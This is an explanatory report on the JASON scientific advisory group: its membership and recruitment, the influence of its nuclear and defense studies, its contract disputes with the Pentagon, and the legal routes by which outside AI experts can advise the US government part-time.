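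It is harder to connect the protests with resignations. Of the four names SESPA removed, one belonged to a man who had died and the others to James Bjorken, Blankenbecler and Salpeter, who had left JASON. Blankenbecler had left years before the confrontations. Salpeter had left only recently, but his reason is unclear. The pressure continued into 1973. Dyson had asked a scientist how to improve a series of conferences, and that January the scientist wrote back telling him to "cease all your services for the Pentagon". Science for the People printed the letter in *Light in the Sewer*.

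JASON moved from IDA to SRI in 1973, the year after the protests, which suggests but does not prove a connection. JASON may also have wanted a host with more civilian work. IDA received 90 percent of its government income from the Defense Department in 1970, and its vice president for research had said in 1969 that it did not expect to shift its efforts to civilian projects.

The encyclopedia article *JASON (advisory group)* says some members who opposed the war left, while others steered JASON toward unclassified civilian work. The protests may have encouraged the move toward civilian work but did not start it. In January 1971, before the Pentagon Papers came out, JASON's steering committee discussed working for Congress. By October 1972 JASON was already doing studies for the Department of Transportation and the White House science office.

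## How has JASON found new members?

JASON's founders first recruited their friends. They listed the people they most wanted to work with and invited them to a presentation in Washington, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), an essay that admires the early group. About 80 percent joined. JASON started with about 20 members, so the founders probably invited no more than 25 people.

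JASON's members knew the candidates personally, which let them overlook things that might have troubled a government office. Freeman Dyson had no doctorate. Nicholas Christofilos had worked for an elevator maintenance business in Greece and designed particle accelerators in his spare time. American physicists ignored his letters until they noticed that he had anticipated some of their recent advances. Other candidates had made radical political statements. Charles Townes proposed protecting the group from attack with a panel of senior advisers, about three quarters of them well-known conservative hawks.

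Britain tried for years to set up its own JASON, with help from JASON's leaders, but Palladium says that British physicists did not want to join. American physicists were more used to military work, and their universities depended on it. In 1964 more than 20 percent of Caltech's budget came from the Defense Department.

### Why friends were no longer enough

Finkbeiner says that the first Jasons had either worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, or trained under people who had. Wolfgang Panofsky, a member since 1965, wrote in Physics Today that everyone in JASON and the agencies behind it had been colleagues on the project. This cannot be quite right, because one early member, Richard Blankenbecler, was still a boy when the war ended. These ties weakened with each generation, and a scientist who started a career in the 1980s might not know anybody at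 the Pentagon.

Candidates also came to have less free time in the summer. Most of the first members were theorists, who could put their own work aside for six weeks, but later candidates were more likely to have laboratories, where students and experiments needed attention all year.

Family life was another obstacle. In the early summers, members rented houses near one another, their wives became friends, their children grew up together, and the families put on plays at a Fourth of July party. This depended on the wives being free to spend the summer wherever JASON met. A scientist whose spouse has a job at home has to go alone or find a way for both of them to leave.

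JASON had doubled to more than 40 members by the late 1960s, so Palladium is wrong that it had added only a few since its founding. Palladium gives this as one reason JASON dwindled after the Vietnam War protests, the other being that many members quietly left. The war did make recruiting harder. In the early 1980s, an official at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), JASON's former host, tried to interest young academics in military problems and found them apathetic. In proceedings published by IDA (2016), the official attributes this to the memory of Vietnam and the tensions of the Cold War.

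### Beyond physics

JASON had a few members from outside physics in the 1960s, including the oceanographer Walter Munk and the chemist Robert Gomer. By the early 1970s its main sponsor, DARPA, had expanded into materials and computer science, and JASON began adding more non-physicists, "after some acrimony", according to Finkbeiner. New sponsors had JASON study other subjects, including pollution from supersonic airliners, early climate models and, for the Navy, the waves that submarines leave beneath the ocean's surface. By the end of the 1980s it had computer scientists, mathematicians, astronomers, geoscientists, materials scientists and engineers.

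JASON's physicists had found that they sometimes needed specialists from other fields. In Edelstein's online discussion, Finkbeiner says that JASON's first attempt at climate science repeated work that others had already done. A later attempt was more useful because the Energy Department asked for help with specific problems that suited the members' backgrounds. JASON had more success with ocean acoustic tomography, which uses sound to measure ocean temperatures. The Jasons who worked on it, Munk and Carl Wunsch, were both eminent oceanographers.

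Biologists joined JASON in the 1990s. JASON ran training sessions to help physicists and biologists understand each other, and taught physicists to sequence DNA. Its later studies covered genetically engineered germs, a possible link between Navy sonar and stranded whales, and the benefits of analyzing the genes of all military personnel. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist, became its head in 2011.

DARPA did not think the change had gone far enough. In 2002, after JASON refused to admit three people DARPA had named, the agency ended its contract and said the group was too focused on physics. "That's nonsense," the physicist Roy Schwitters replied in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). The Nautilus Institute put the number of non-physicists at 19 out of 50-odd members. Schwitters could fairly say that JASON had broadened, but physicists were still a clear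 majority more than ten years after the Cold War ended.

| Year | Members | Non-physicists | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | Almost none | None |
| Late 1960s | More than 40 | A few | None |
| 2002 | About 50 | 19 | About 10% |
| 2007 | About 40 active | Fewer than half | 4 or 5 |
| 2011 | 30 to 40 | About half | About 10% |
| 2019 | About 65 | — | — |
| 2026 | About 70 | — | — |

Counts of JASON's members almost doubled after 2011, probably because the larger figures include senior advisers, a less active role that members take at age 65. Only 23 people joined from 2010 to 2019, so a group of 30 to 40 could not have reached 65 members even if nobody had left. Older counts have the same problem. Aftergood's estimate that Finkbeiner had interviewed about half of the membership implies a total of about 70 in 2006, but a year later she counted about 40 active members.

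### The slow entry of women

JASON had no women for more than twenty years, until the astrophysicist Claire Max joined in 1983. UC Santa Cruz's *Claire Max Laser Focused* (2021) describes the group she entered as "exclusive and secretive".

Women made up about 10 percent of JASON's members in both 2002 and 2011. Finkbeiner thought in 2007 that this reflected science as a whole, because she estimated that women were also about 10 percent of physicists. Physics alone is not a good comparison, because more than a third of JASON's members already came from other fields, some of which, such as biology, had many more women. However, JASON chose mainly from among senior scientists, and women were scarcer at that level in every field.

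Women made up a larger share of the next recruits, nine of the 23 people (39 percent) who joined from 2010 to 2019. The membership as a whole changed slowly. If the four or five women who were members in 2007 all stayed, JASON had 13 or 14 women by 2019, about a fifth of its 65 members. That year the physicist Ellen Williams became the first woman to head the group.

### Getting in, and coming back

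An existing member must nominate each new member, who takes part on a trial basis. The steering committee decides whom to admit. Schwitters said that candidates had to be distinguished in their research and able to get a security clearance. The trial can test whether a person can argue usefully about an unfamiliar subject for weeks at a time, which a list of publications does not show.

Two to five people join JASON each year, so replacing 40 active members takes between 8 and 20 years. Recruitment used to be even slower. About 100 people had belonged by 2007, which means that after the first 20, fewer than two joined per year on average. Having so few openings explains much of the delay in bringing in women and biologists, because the membership changes slowly even when JASON chooses different kinds of people.

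JASON also has to get its members to come back, which Finkbeiner in 2011 called the group's biggest challenge. Members call this the "sticking coefficient", a term physicists use for the fraction of atoms that stay on a surface after hitting it. Some Jasons skipped summers or came only for certain studies. "It can't be done casually," one member told her. Scientists with laboratories may be able to take part only casually, so recruiting more of them gave JASON expertise but probably made attendance worse.

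To find out what the group was missing, Joyce planned to survey the members, choose keywords for each one's expertise and ask regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it pushes JASON toward hiring specialists. Its members worry about that because they think they are most original when they know enough to understand a problem but have never worked on it. One sponsor used to warn his colleagues that the Jasons' ideas would sound crazy and might be wrong or impractical, but were worth hearing.

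### A training program for advisers

IDA responded to the apathy of young academics by creating the Defense Science Study Group, which introduces professors of science and engineering to military problems. DARPA agreed to pay for it as an experiment. When the first 15 members met in December 1985, the organizer left them alone to decide on their conditions for taking part. They wanted to replace IDA's name for the group, the Young Scientists Program, and they wanted nothing to do with "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles. They would not meet its staff, hear about its work or take its money. IDA accepted both conditions.

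The program requires much less of its members than JASON does. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), each class meets for about 20 days a year over two years, in two one-week sessions each summer and two three-day sessions during the academic year. Members visit military bases, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, and write short studies on subjects they choose. University leaders and people connected with the program nominate candidates. IDA usually picks each class from more than 150 nominees, considering their academic record, breadth of interests, field and region. At the last session, JASON and several other advisory bodies explain how to take part in their work.

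One former member said the program had taught academics to speak about subjects outside their own field, which advisory boards expect them to do. It also showed them the legal and practical limits on what the Defense Department can do with a new technology. Both lessons would help Jasons, since their sponsors sometimes find them naive.

By 2016 the program had taken in 226 people from 67 universities, and nearly half had served on defense advisory boards. Steven Koonin, an early member of the program, chaired JASON in 2002. But IDA's figure for board service covers ten boards and does not show how many people joined JASON. Some of these professors would probably have become advisers anyway, since they had agreed to spend 40 days learning about defense.

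The program is also small. It takes in seven or eight people a year, so if half of them go on to advise, it supplies about four a year for all ten boards. JASON alone wants two to five. A speaker at the program's 30th anniversary symposium called its 200 alumni impressive but few compared with the number of American academics.

### Choosing from within

JASON chooses its own members mainly to stay independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* argues that self-selection prevents outsiders from skewing the group's studies. Self-selection also protects standards, because scientists can judge other scientists better than most officials can.

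According to an essay in Palladium, JASON became less cohesive and less elite as it recruited beyond its old network and grew more diverse, and cliques formed. Nobel Prizes offer some support for the claim that it became less elite. Seven of the first members won one, but only four of the 80 or so who joined later had done so by 2007. However, many later recruits worked in fields without a Nobel Prize, such as mathematics, computer science and oceanography, and the younger ones had had less time to win. Some loss of cohesion is more plausible, since a biologist and a particle physicist have less in common than two theorists who shared an office, but a close group of theorists would have been poorly equipped to study biological weapons.

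The opposite criticism, that JASON recruits too narrowly, is stronger. People tend to nominate people they know, and JASON's history suggests that it seldom looked beyond its own circle without outside pressure. It took on scientists from other fields when its sponsors began asking questions that physicists could not answer well. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reported that all of its members were tenured professors from major research universities. By that standard, the group would probably have turned away Christofilos. SNAC's later profile describes members as "largely" university professors, so the practice may have loosened.

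This matters most for computer science and artificial intelligence. JASON has had computer scientists since at least the 1980s, and it has studied cybersecurity and the use of AI in health care. One can't tell from these studies how many members are AI researchers, because Jasons often work on subjects outside their own fields. JASON doesn't publish a full list of members, and the Nautilus Institute found that professors rarely mentioned their membership on their resumes. Computer scientists who want to advise the Pentagon part-time have another option, the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA.

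Two of the three people DARPA proposed in 2002 were Silicon Valley executives, and the third was an engineer. JASON said they fell short of its research standards, and it may have been right about them. But a preference for tenured professors would also exclude most of the people who build frontier AI, the most capable current models, because they work for companies. Members also need a security clearance, which usually rules out scientists who are not US citizens, including many in American university laboratories. Admitting company researchers would give JASON firsthand knowledge of frontier models, but some of its advice would then come from people with a financial interest in the answer.

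## Has JASON's advice changed decisions, and has independence put it at risk?

JASON's influence is hard to measure. Sponsors own the reports, at least half of the work is secret, and JASON does not formally track what becomes of it. Finkbeiner found that officials would discuss its influence only in general terms or with hypothetical examples. In one example, an agency director correctly suspects that the agency's technology does not work, but the agency's own advisory board is too polite to reject it and recommends more research. The director therefore turns to JASON. One sponsor compared asking JASON to "throwing raw meat to a lion". JASON may often have helped officials do what they were already leaning toward, which is useful but easy to mistake for changing their minds.

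JASON members think they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would never have worked. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows what the canceled programs would have cost or whether officials would have canceled them without JASON. The best evidence comes from public cases in which JASON gave advice on an unsettled question before officials made their decision.

| Case | What followed | Evidence that JASON mattered |
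|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing study, 1995 | Clinton sought a ban on all nuclear explosions | Strong |
| Laser guide star, early 1980s | Much sharper images from telescopes on the ground | Strong for a contribution, weak for sole credit |
| Army rail gun | The Pentagon canceled the program | Moderate |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead, 2007 | Congress refused to pay for it | Mixed |
| Brilliant Pebbles, 1989 | The program continued until 1993 | Weak |

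### Small nuclear tests

In 1995 the Clinton administration wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests, but it still had to decide whether the treaty should allow very small ones. Fourteen scientists took up the question for JASON, including Dyson, Garwin and Zachariasen from the Vietnam studies. In Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), *Nuclear Testing*, they went through what the United States could learn from explosions of different sizes:

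- Below the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, engineers would have to alter a weapon so drastically that the test would reveal little about the real one.
- Up to 100 tons, a test would show only part of how the weapon's first stage works, and the result could be misleading.
- At about 500 tons, a test would show whether the first stage begins to "boost", meaning that fusion gas inside it adds to the explosion. This would be useful, but only if testing continued indefinitely, because the parts that most needed checking would be replacements made years later.
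- Above about 10 kilotons, a test could confirm the repair of a serious defect. The scientists did not expect one, and the treaty would let a country withdraw if its "supreme national interest" required it.

They concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban if it paid for a steady program to monitor its weapons and remake aging parts. They based their confidence in the existing weapons on more than 1,000 past tests.

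The scientists finished the study on 3 August. On 11 August, in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, Clinton (1995) said he would seek a "true zero yield" treaty. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton to sign. He already wanted a treaty, so JASON probably influenced the narrower question of whether to allow small tests, where the timing and content of its advice both fit his decision. The advice also depended on the political assumption, which the scientists stated openly, that the country would not develop new weapon designs.

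Politicians were soon arguing about what JASON had endorsed. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1995) for 5 September, a senator who favored funding the smallest tests cited a magazine article. In it, supporters of the tests claimed JASON's backing, but other senators and the study's chairman, Sidney Drell, disputed that. Drell had the better case, because the scientists had found no persuasive argument for these tests, though they supported experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

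### An artificial star

Jasons helped develop adaptive optics, in which a sensor measures how the atmosphere has distorted the light of a bright star and a flexible mirror corrects the distortion. Only a tiny percentage of stars are bright enough, so researchers thought of making an artificial one with a laser.

Several people apparently thought of this idea independently in the early 1980s, according to *Sodium-layer Synthetic*, an article in the Lincoln Laboratory's journal, so JASON does not deserve sole credit. Julius Feinleib, who worked for an optics company, suggested using laser light scattered by the air. William Happer, a Jason, later proposed making sodium atoms in the upper atmosphere glow. This puts the artificial star higher, so its light passes through more of the air that blurs real stars.

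The air force began sponsoring research in the summer of 1982. In the fall of 1983, Robert Fugate's team pointed a laser close to the North Star and found that the atmosphere distorted the laser light and the starlight in nearly the same way. This first experiment used light scattered by the air rather than by Happer's sodium. Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging* credits Fugate's team and does not mention JASON, but Duffner is the air force laboratory's own historian. When the work became public in May 1991, Fugate showed astronomers an image more than 25 times better than an ordinary one. *Making Stars to See Stars* (Collins 1992) traces the wider program back to DARPA research in the 1970s. Happer's contribution was still important, because large observatories later adopted sodium lasers.

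### Weapons that JASON may have helped to stop

Finkbeiner writes that the Pentagon's research office canceled the army's electric tank gun, or rail gun, on JASON's advice. Her account is specific and she knew the group well, but she does not name the officials or say what else they considered.

Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit to destroy missiles in flight, is a weaker example of JASON's influence. JASON was one of several groups that reviewed the plan in 1989. The program continued for about four more years and ended under a new president, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. These political changes are a more likely explanation for its end than JASON's review.

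The Reliable Replacement Warhead shows how JASON can get credit for a decision that others had largely made. The NNSA started the program in 2004 to develop a warhead that would be safer, easier to maintain, and possible to approve without a nuclear test. Finkbeiner says a JASON study "helped to doom" it. But a House subcommittee had already voted to cut $45 million from the program after a critical report by other experts, according to Physics Today's *Weapons experts and Congress slow warhead program* (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reported that the full House voted that June to remove all the program's money. JASON's summary came more than two months later, on 29 August, according to the Arms Control Association.

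JASON's review of the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) said that "certification is not yet assured" and asked for more work. The NNSA's press release, *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW*, quoted its administrator as pleased that the Jasons thought "we are on the right track". Congress then gave the warhead no money, as FAS's *Congress Zeroes Out Money for the Reliable Replacement Warhead* reported. The review probably made it harder for supporters to restore the money. An earlier JASON study may have mattered more, because it found in 2006 that most plutonium cores would last at least a century, which weakened the argument for replacing warheads at all.

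In 2009 JASON found no evidence that aging, or the NNSA's program for extending warheads' lives, had made it riskier to certify the existing weapons. In *JASON LEP Study*, the arms control analyst Lewis (2009) wrote, "Warhead replacement is dead. Or it should be." The NNSA later resumed designing new warheads, and it now needs plutonium for them.

### The plutonium study

The core of a nuclear weapon, called a pit, contains plutonium that slowly decays and damages the surrounding metal. Some of the damage repairs itself. A weapon's margin is the gap between the smallest explosion its first stage might produce and the smallest that would be enough. A pit reaches the end of its life when aging has reduced this margin too far. That point differs from one weapon to another, so no single age limit applies to every pit.

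The existing pits are about 43 years old on average. JASON had issued a reassuring report on pit aging in 2006, and it returned to the subject in 2019. The Jasons said they had not had enough time for a full study, and criticized the NNSA for neglecting research on aging. But they also advised it to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. Officials have used this advice to justify their production plans, although Liang dates the current plan to 2018, the year before the advice. The plan calls for 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

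Congress required the NNSA to carry out ten years of research on aging, at an expected cost of $1 billion. It also ordered a full JASON study in a spending act for fiscal year 2024. While that study was still under way, Senator Warren and several colleagues wrote to the energy secretary, asking him to pause the Savannah River plant and pointing out that the study might call the whole program into question (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

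In the March 2026 summary, JASON reported that the laboratories had found no relevant degradation before 2010 but had seen some effects since. It found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly", with no effect yet on confidence in the weapons, but gave no new estimate of how long pits will last. If the NNSA funds and organizes the research well, updated assessments for each weapon should be ready by fiscal year 2030. JASON wanted the NNSA to speed up work on Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of plutonium in experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It also recommended establishing the ability to make pits, which "may be needed" if aging causes problems later.

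The NNSA had released the summaries of JASON's two earlier reviews. This time it blacked out the entire text when the Union of Concerned Scientists requested it. The group published the blank pages in July with a statement, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), suggesting that the agency might be suppressing science that contradicted its program. The stated reason for restricting the document, "Critical Technology", is unconvincing because the text the NNSA released on 7 August contains no measurements or design details. The full report is still secret.

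Because of the delay, the summary came out three weeks after the 16 July deadline for public comments on the NNSA's draft environmental statement about pit production. SRS Watch (2026), a group that monitors the Savannah River site, submitted the summary as evidence anyway and argued that the NNSA should accept it late.

### How each side uses the study

Campaigners emphasize the finding about slow aging. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) contrasts it with the draft environmental statement, in which the NNSA wrote that many aging pits would need replacing "in the coming years". The group also argues that all the new pits are for new warheads, not for maintaining existing ones. Its director, Jay Coghlan, said that the "plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water".

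Some of the campaigners' claims go further than JASON, which vouched for the weapons' performance today but not for the next fifty years. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says that little, if anything, has changed since 2006, although the Jasons described effects that nobody had seen in 2006. An introductory line to Spaulding and Asplund (2026), *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, refers to "a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist". Spaulding and Asplund are more careful in the article itself, where they write that the plutonium is aging slowly.

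Fretwell (2026) writes in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released* that the NNSA "interprets the report differently". The agency can point to JASON's recommendation on production. It can also argue that a plant is insurance, and that waiting until pits start to fail would be too late because a plant takes so long to build. It expects to finish the one at Savannah River between late 2031 and mid-2035. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, made a similar argument in 2021. He said that nobody could prove whether the old pits would work or fail, and that making new ones would take the problem "off the table".

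This is a reasonable argument for having some capacity, but it does not show that the country needs 80 pits a year. Because pits age slowly, a smaller or later program might be enough. The disagreement is mostly about the number, and the Jasons did not recommend one in the public summary. Both sides can quote them, because they reported a reassuring finding but also advised preparing as a precaution.

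The study has not visibly slowed the program. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported that in October the NNSA set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River. In 2018 the agency had expected to spend $1.8 billion to $4.6 billion on converting the site. Even a more critical study might not have stopped the work, because the NNSA has a technical reason for it and Congress has also required the agency to be able to make 80 pits a year. Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* describes five public meetings in May where officials presented the two-site plan, before anyone outside the government could read JASON's findings.

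### DARPA's three candidates

In late 2001, DARPA began insisting that JASON admit three DARPA candidates. JASON took a serious risk by refusing, because the agency handled its contract and supplied nearly half of its budget.

According to Physics Today, DARPA did not complain that JASON was too focused on physics until after JASON had refused to admit DARPA's nominees. This suggests the main issue was control of the membership. But a sincere wish for less physics could well explain why DARPA chose the two Silicon Valley executives.

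JASON's other sponsors still wanted its work. They provided more than half of its money, but they paid through DARPA's contract and could not easily replace it. The office of the secretary of defense asked the research office above DARPA to see whether "it makes sense to retain them". On 10 May 2002 the research office signed a $3.3 million contract that ran through the end of the year. JASON had about 15 studies to work on that summer. It had kept control of its membership at little financial cost, though the Nautilus Institute reports that the dispute alienated many members. They feared that the Pentagon's attitude would discourage other scientists from advising it.

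### The Pentagon ends the contract

By 2011 Finkbeiner thought JASON's position was secure, but eight years later the research office that had rescued it decided to drop it. The Pentagon had begun seeking bids for a new five-year contract in November 2018. It canceled the competition on 28 March 2019, three days before the old contract expired.

The Pentagon had told MITRE that it needed only one study. It also told Defense News that it was saving money and that an open-ended arrangement no longer made sense. The savings would have been small. Levinson, in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, puts average spending at $6.6 million a year, about a thousandth of one percent of the Pentagon's budget. Critics replied that JASON could not survive on occasional studies because its finances depended on steady work.

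Nobody has established whether there was another reason. In *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, Aftergood (2019) reported that an official who explained the contract did not know why the Pentagon had canceled it. The research office refused to discuss the matter. The Federation of American Scientists later wrote that the office's head, Mike Griffin, had "abruptly refused" to renew its sponsorship. In *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, the watchdog group POGO described a government that disliked second-guessing and noted that the Navy had just decided to abolish its own research advisory committee after 73 years. That is suggestive, but no public evidence connects the decision with a particular JASON report. Independence clearly caused the crisis of 2002 and may have contributed to the one in 2019.

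### Who rescued JASON

The cancellation became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper, chair of a House subcommittee on nuclear forces, asked NNSA head Lisa Gordon-Hagerty about it at a hearing. She replied that her agency had studies under way with JASON. On 25 April the NNSA announced that it would hire MITRE, without competition, to keep the group running until the end of January 2020. It was planning studies of cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions, and plutonium aging.

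Aftergood (2019) reported in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* that members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote in May that the cancellation could harm national security. That December, the annual defense act directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". An extension worth up to $10.4 million followed in January 2020. But the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. The Pentagon then held the competition that led to MITRE's 2021 contract.

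Having several sponsors helped much more in 2019 than in 2002, because the NNSA could write its own contract and needed the work soon. An advisory group is safer if at least one sponsor can take over its administration at short notice. Congress took eight months to act, but unlike the sponsors, it could give the Pentagon an order. The order had little effect until Congress also provided money.

JASON had allies in Congress partly because legislators used its work. Congress has sometimes refused to renew a weapons program's funding until JASON reviewed it. PSAC worked mainly for the president, and few legislators had their own reason to save it.

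### JASON's sponsors today

The Pentagon's research office again manages the contract. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to raise the contract's maximum value, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). HigherGov's records show that by then it had placed orders worth $52.3 million, which was more than the original limit. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced who will hold the next contract, but the order placed in March lets JASON continue in the meantime.

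JASON's sponsors have included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which operates spy satellites), and civilian agencies. In 2020 JASON advised the Census Bureau on analyzing business data securely and the National Science Foundation on protecting astronomy from large groups of satellites. But Levinson found that the Pentagon provided all the funding under JASON's main contract from 2014 to 2018, and the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, provided most of it in the next two years.

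JASON owes a good deal to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose largest program it has to judge. The NNSA kept the group going in 2019 partly to get a study of plutonium aging. Seven years later, the agency tried to keep the public from reading the summary of the full study.

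## How can outside AI experts advise the US government part-time today?

An AI researcher who wants to keep a university or company job can advise the government in four main ways: joining an advisory committee, becoming a temporary government employee, working through a contractor (as Jasons do), or becoming an officer in the military reserve. The first two overlap, since most outsiders on advisory committees are also temporary employees.

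### Advisory committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in October 1972, a few months before Nixon announced the end of PSAC's supporting office. The act covers groups with outside members that the president or an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. The agency has to file a charter and normally give at least 15 days' public notice of each meeting. The public can usually attend and read the committee's papers. The members' points of view have to be fairly balanced. The charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

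Officials normally choose the members, who do not have to be scientists. A committee can close a meeting to discuss classified information and keep the related papers secret, but the agency still has to announce the meeting. The charter and the notice take weeks, and finding and vetting members usually takes much longer.

A committee can follow all these rules without being independent. Seck (2026) reports in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth will lead a new board of up to 20 people that will advise him. Three of his officials will also sit on it. Hegseth had closed many of the Pentagon's advisory committees the year before.

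### Special government employees

A special government employee may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, more than four times the 30 days a Jason might work in a summer. An agency can give this status to almost anyone whose expertise it needs, but it does not usually do so for committee members who represent an industry or interest group.

A criminal statute makes it hard for people from AI companies to advise the government, because it bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or their outside employer's. New advisers report their investments and other jobs to the agency's ethics office, usually in confidence, so the public cannot check for conflicts. An official may waive the ban if the government needs the person's help enough, and the public can ask to see the waiver. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's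 adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, worked under such waivers.

Members of FACA committees have a partial exemption that lets them advise on a policy affecting a whole industry even if their employer belongs to it. But the exemption does not cover shares in the employer, and AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares. A researcher with a large holding would have to sell it, stay out of the discussion or get a waiver.

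An agency can make the appointment itself fairly quickly. The ethics review takes longer, and a security clearance can add months.

### Contractors, and whether FACA covers JASON

Jasons work through MITRE, so they are not government employees and the criminal conflict-of-interest law does not normally apply to them. MITRE and the sponsor deal with conflicts under the contract instead. JASON does not have to open its meetings or publish a list of members. Only a few people join each year, so getting in is slow.

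The government also has more control over what the public sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* includes a 2018 study of satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office. The study was originally unclassified but for official use only, and the government classified it after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

FACA very probably does not apply to JASON. In 1989 the Supreme Court interpreted the word "utilized" in the act narrowly, so that the act would not cover every private group officials consult. A year later, in *Food Chemical News v. Young*, a federal appeals court ruled that FACA did not apply to a panel that a federation of biology societies had assembled under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, because the contractor had created the panel and the agency did not control it. Federal regulations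 now make the same exception.

JASON seems to fit this exception well. Its members choose one another, and in 2002 it refused to admit three people DARPA had named. It sometimes chooses its own subject too. In 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it "charged itself" with studying how universities could safely reopen their laboratories during the pandemic. No court appears to have ruled on JASON itself, and a critic could point out that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to use JASON. But the courts have mainly asked who controls a group, and JASON would have a weaker case if it let sponsors pick its members.

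### Officers in the reserve

In June 2025 the Army Reserve created Detachment 201, a unit for technology executives, and made four of them lieutenant colonels. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, which is half the time a JASON member works in a summer.

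The Army can commission outside AI experts directly, without the long training that most new officers go through. Reserve officers count as special government employees while on active duty for training, so the conflict-of-interest law for those employees applies to them. They are not an advisory committee that has to meet in public, and they can work on secret subjects if they have clearances.

It isn't obvious why the executives needed to be officers, since civilians could already advise the military part-time or full-time. Brynt Parmeter, then the Pentagon's chief of talent management, acknowledged this in *What Big Tech's Band of Execs Will Do in the Army*, but said the Pentagon wanted "to go beyond that".

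The Army says there is no conflict of interest because the executives have no say in its contracts with companies. That restriction addresses the most direct conflict, but advice about which technologies the Army needs can still affect later contracts. A month before Bosworth joined, Meta announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to pursue military work. The Next Web reports that Palantir now supplies the Pentagon's main AI system and that at least eight companies are allowed to run AI on its classified networks. As the military uses more commercial AI, it will be harder to find an executive who knows the technology and has nothing to gain.

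### The boards in use

PSAC's successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is a FACA committee. Trump re-established it in January 2025 with up to 24 members, co-chaired by his science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The first members, named in March 2026, were mostly technology executives and investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whereas PSAC had consisted mainly of academic scientists. The new council's members know the AI industry far better than most professors do, but many of their companies have a great deal to gain or lose from AI policy.

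The Pentagon formed the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board in early 2026 by merging two older groups. One was the Defense Science Board, which dated from 1956 and had up to 45 members. They served one to four years as special government employees, usually unpaid, and met every August for a summer study. The Defense Science Board's work covered some aspects of autonomous weapons. Its 2016 report on unmanned undersea vehicles, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that occasional contact with an operator could make autonomy less technically demanding.

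The other was the Defense Innovation Board, whose first chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2019 it proposed ethical principles for the military's use of AI, and the Pentagon adopted a version of them a few months later. The part-time board clearly affected AI policy, although its principles were general and others had to do the difficult technical work.

The air force's Scientific Advisory Board draws mostly on the traditional defense world. In *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, Smith (2026) reports that the July 2026 appointees come from organizations such as Iowa State University, Sandia National Laboratories, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the defense company RTX. Several formerly held senior posts at Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman or NASA. Smith mentions no frontier AI developer among their employers. The secretary of the air force nominated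 all 14 and Hegseth approved them.

### The lawsuit over Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need. SpaceX head Elon Musk, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead it under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a center run by MITRE will manage the study and write the final report. The group first met on the day Hegseth announced it, which a new FACA committee could not ordinarily have done.

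The watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO sued the Pentagon on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the project is an advisory committee and is breaking the law by working without a charter and in private. It also argues that the project's membership is unbalanced. Musk and Luckey have large financial interests in what it recommends, and none of the announced members represents people worried about the risks of relying on AI in war. The groups want the court to halt the project and bar the Pentagon from acting on its advice until the project complies with FACA.

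Those suing over the Pentagon's future warfare panel believe defense executives should not shape the military's priorities, according to *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026). They ask for less in the lawsuit, since a balanced committee could still include Musk and Luckey.

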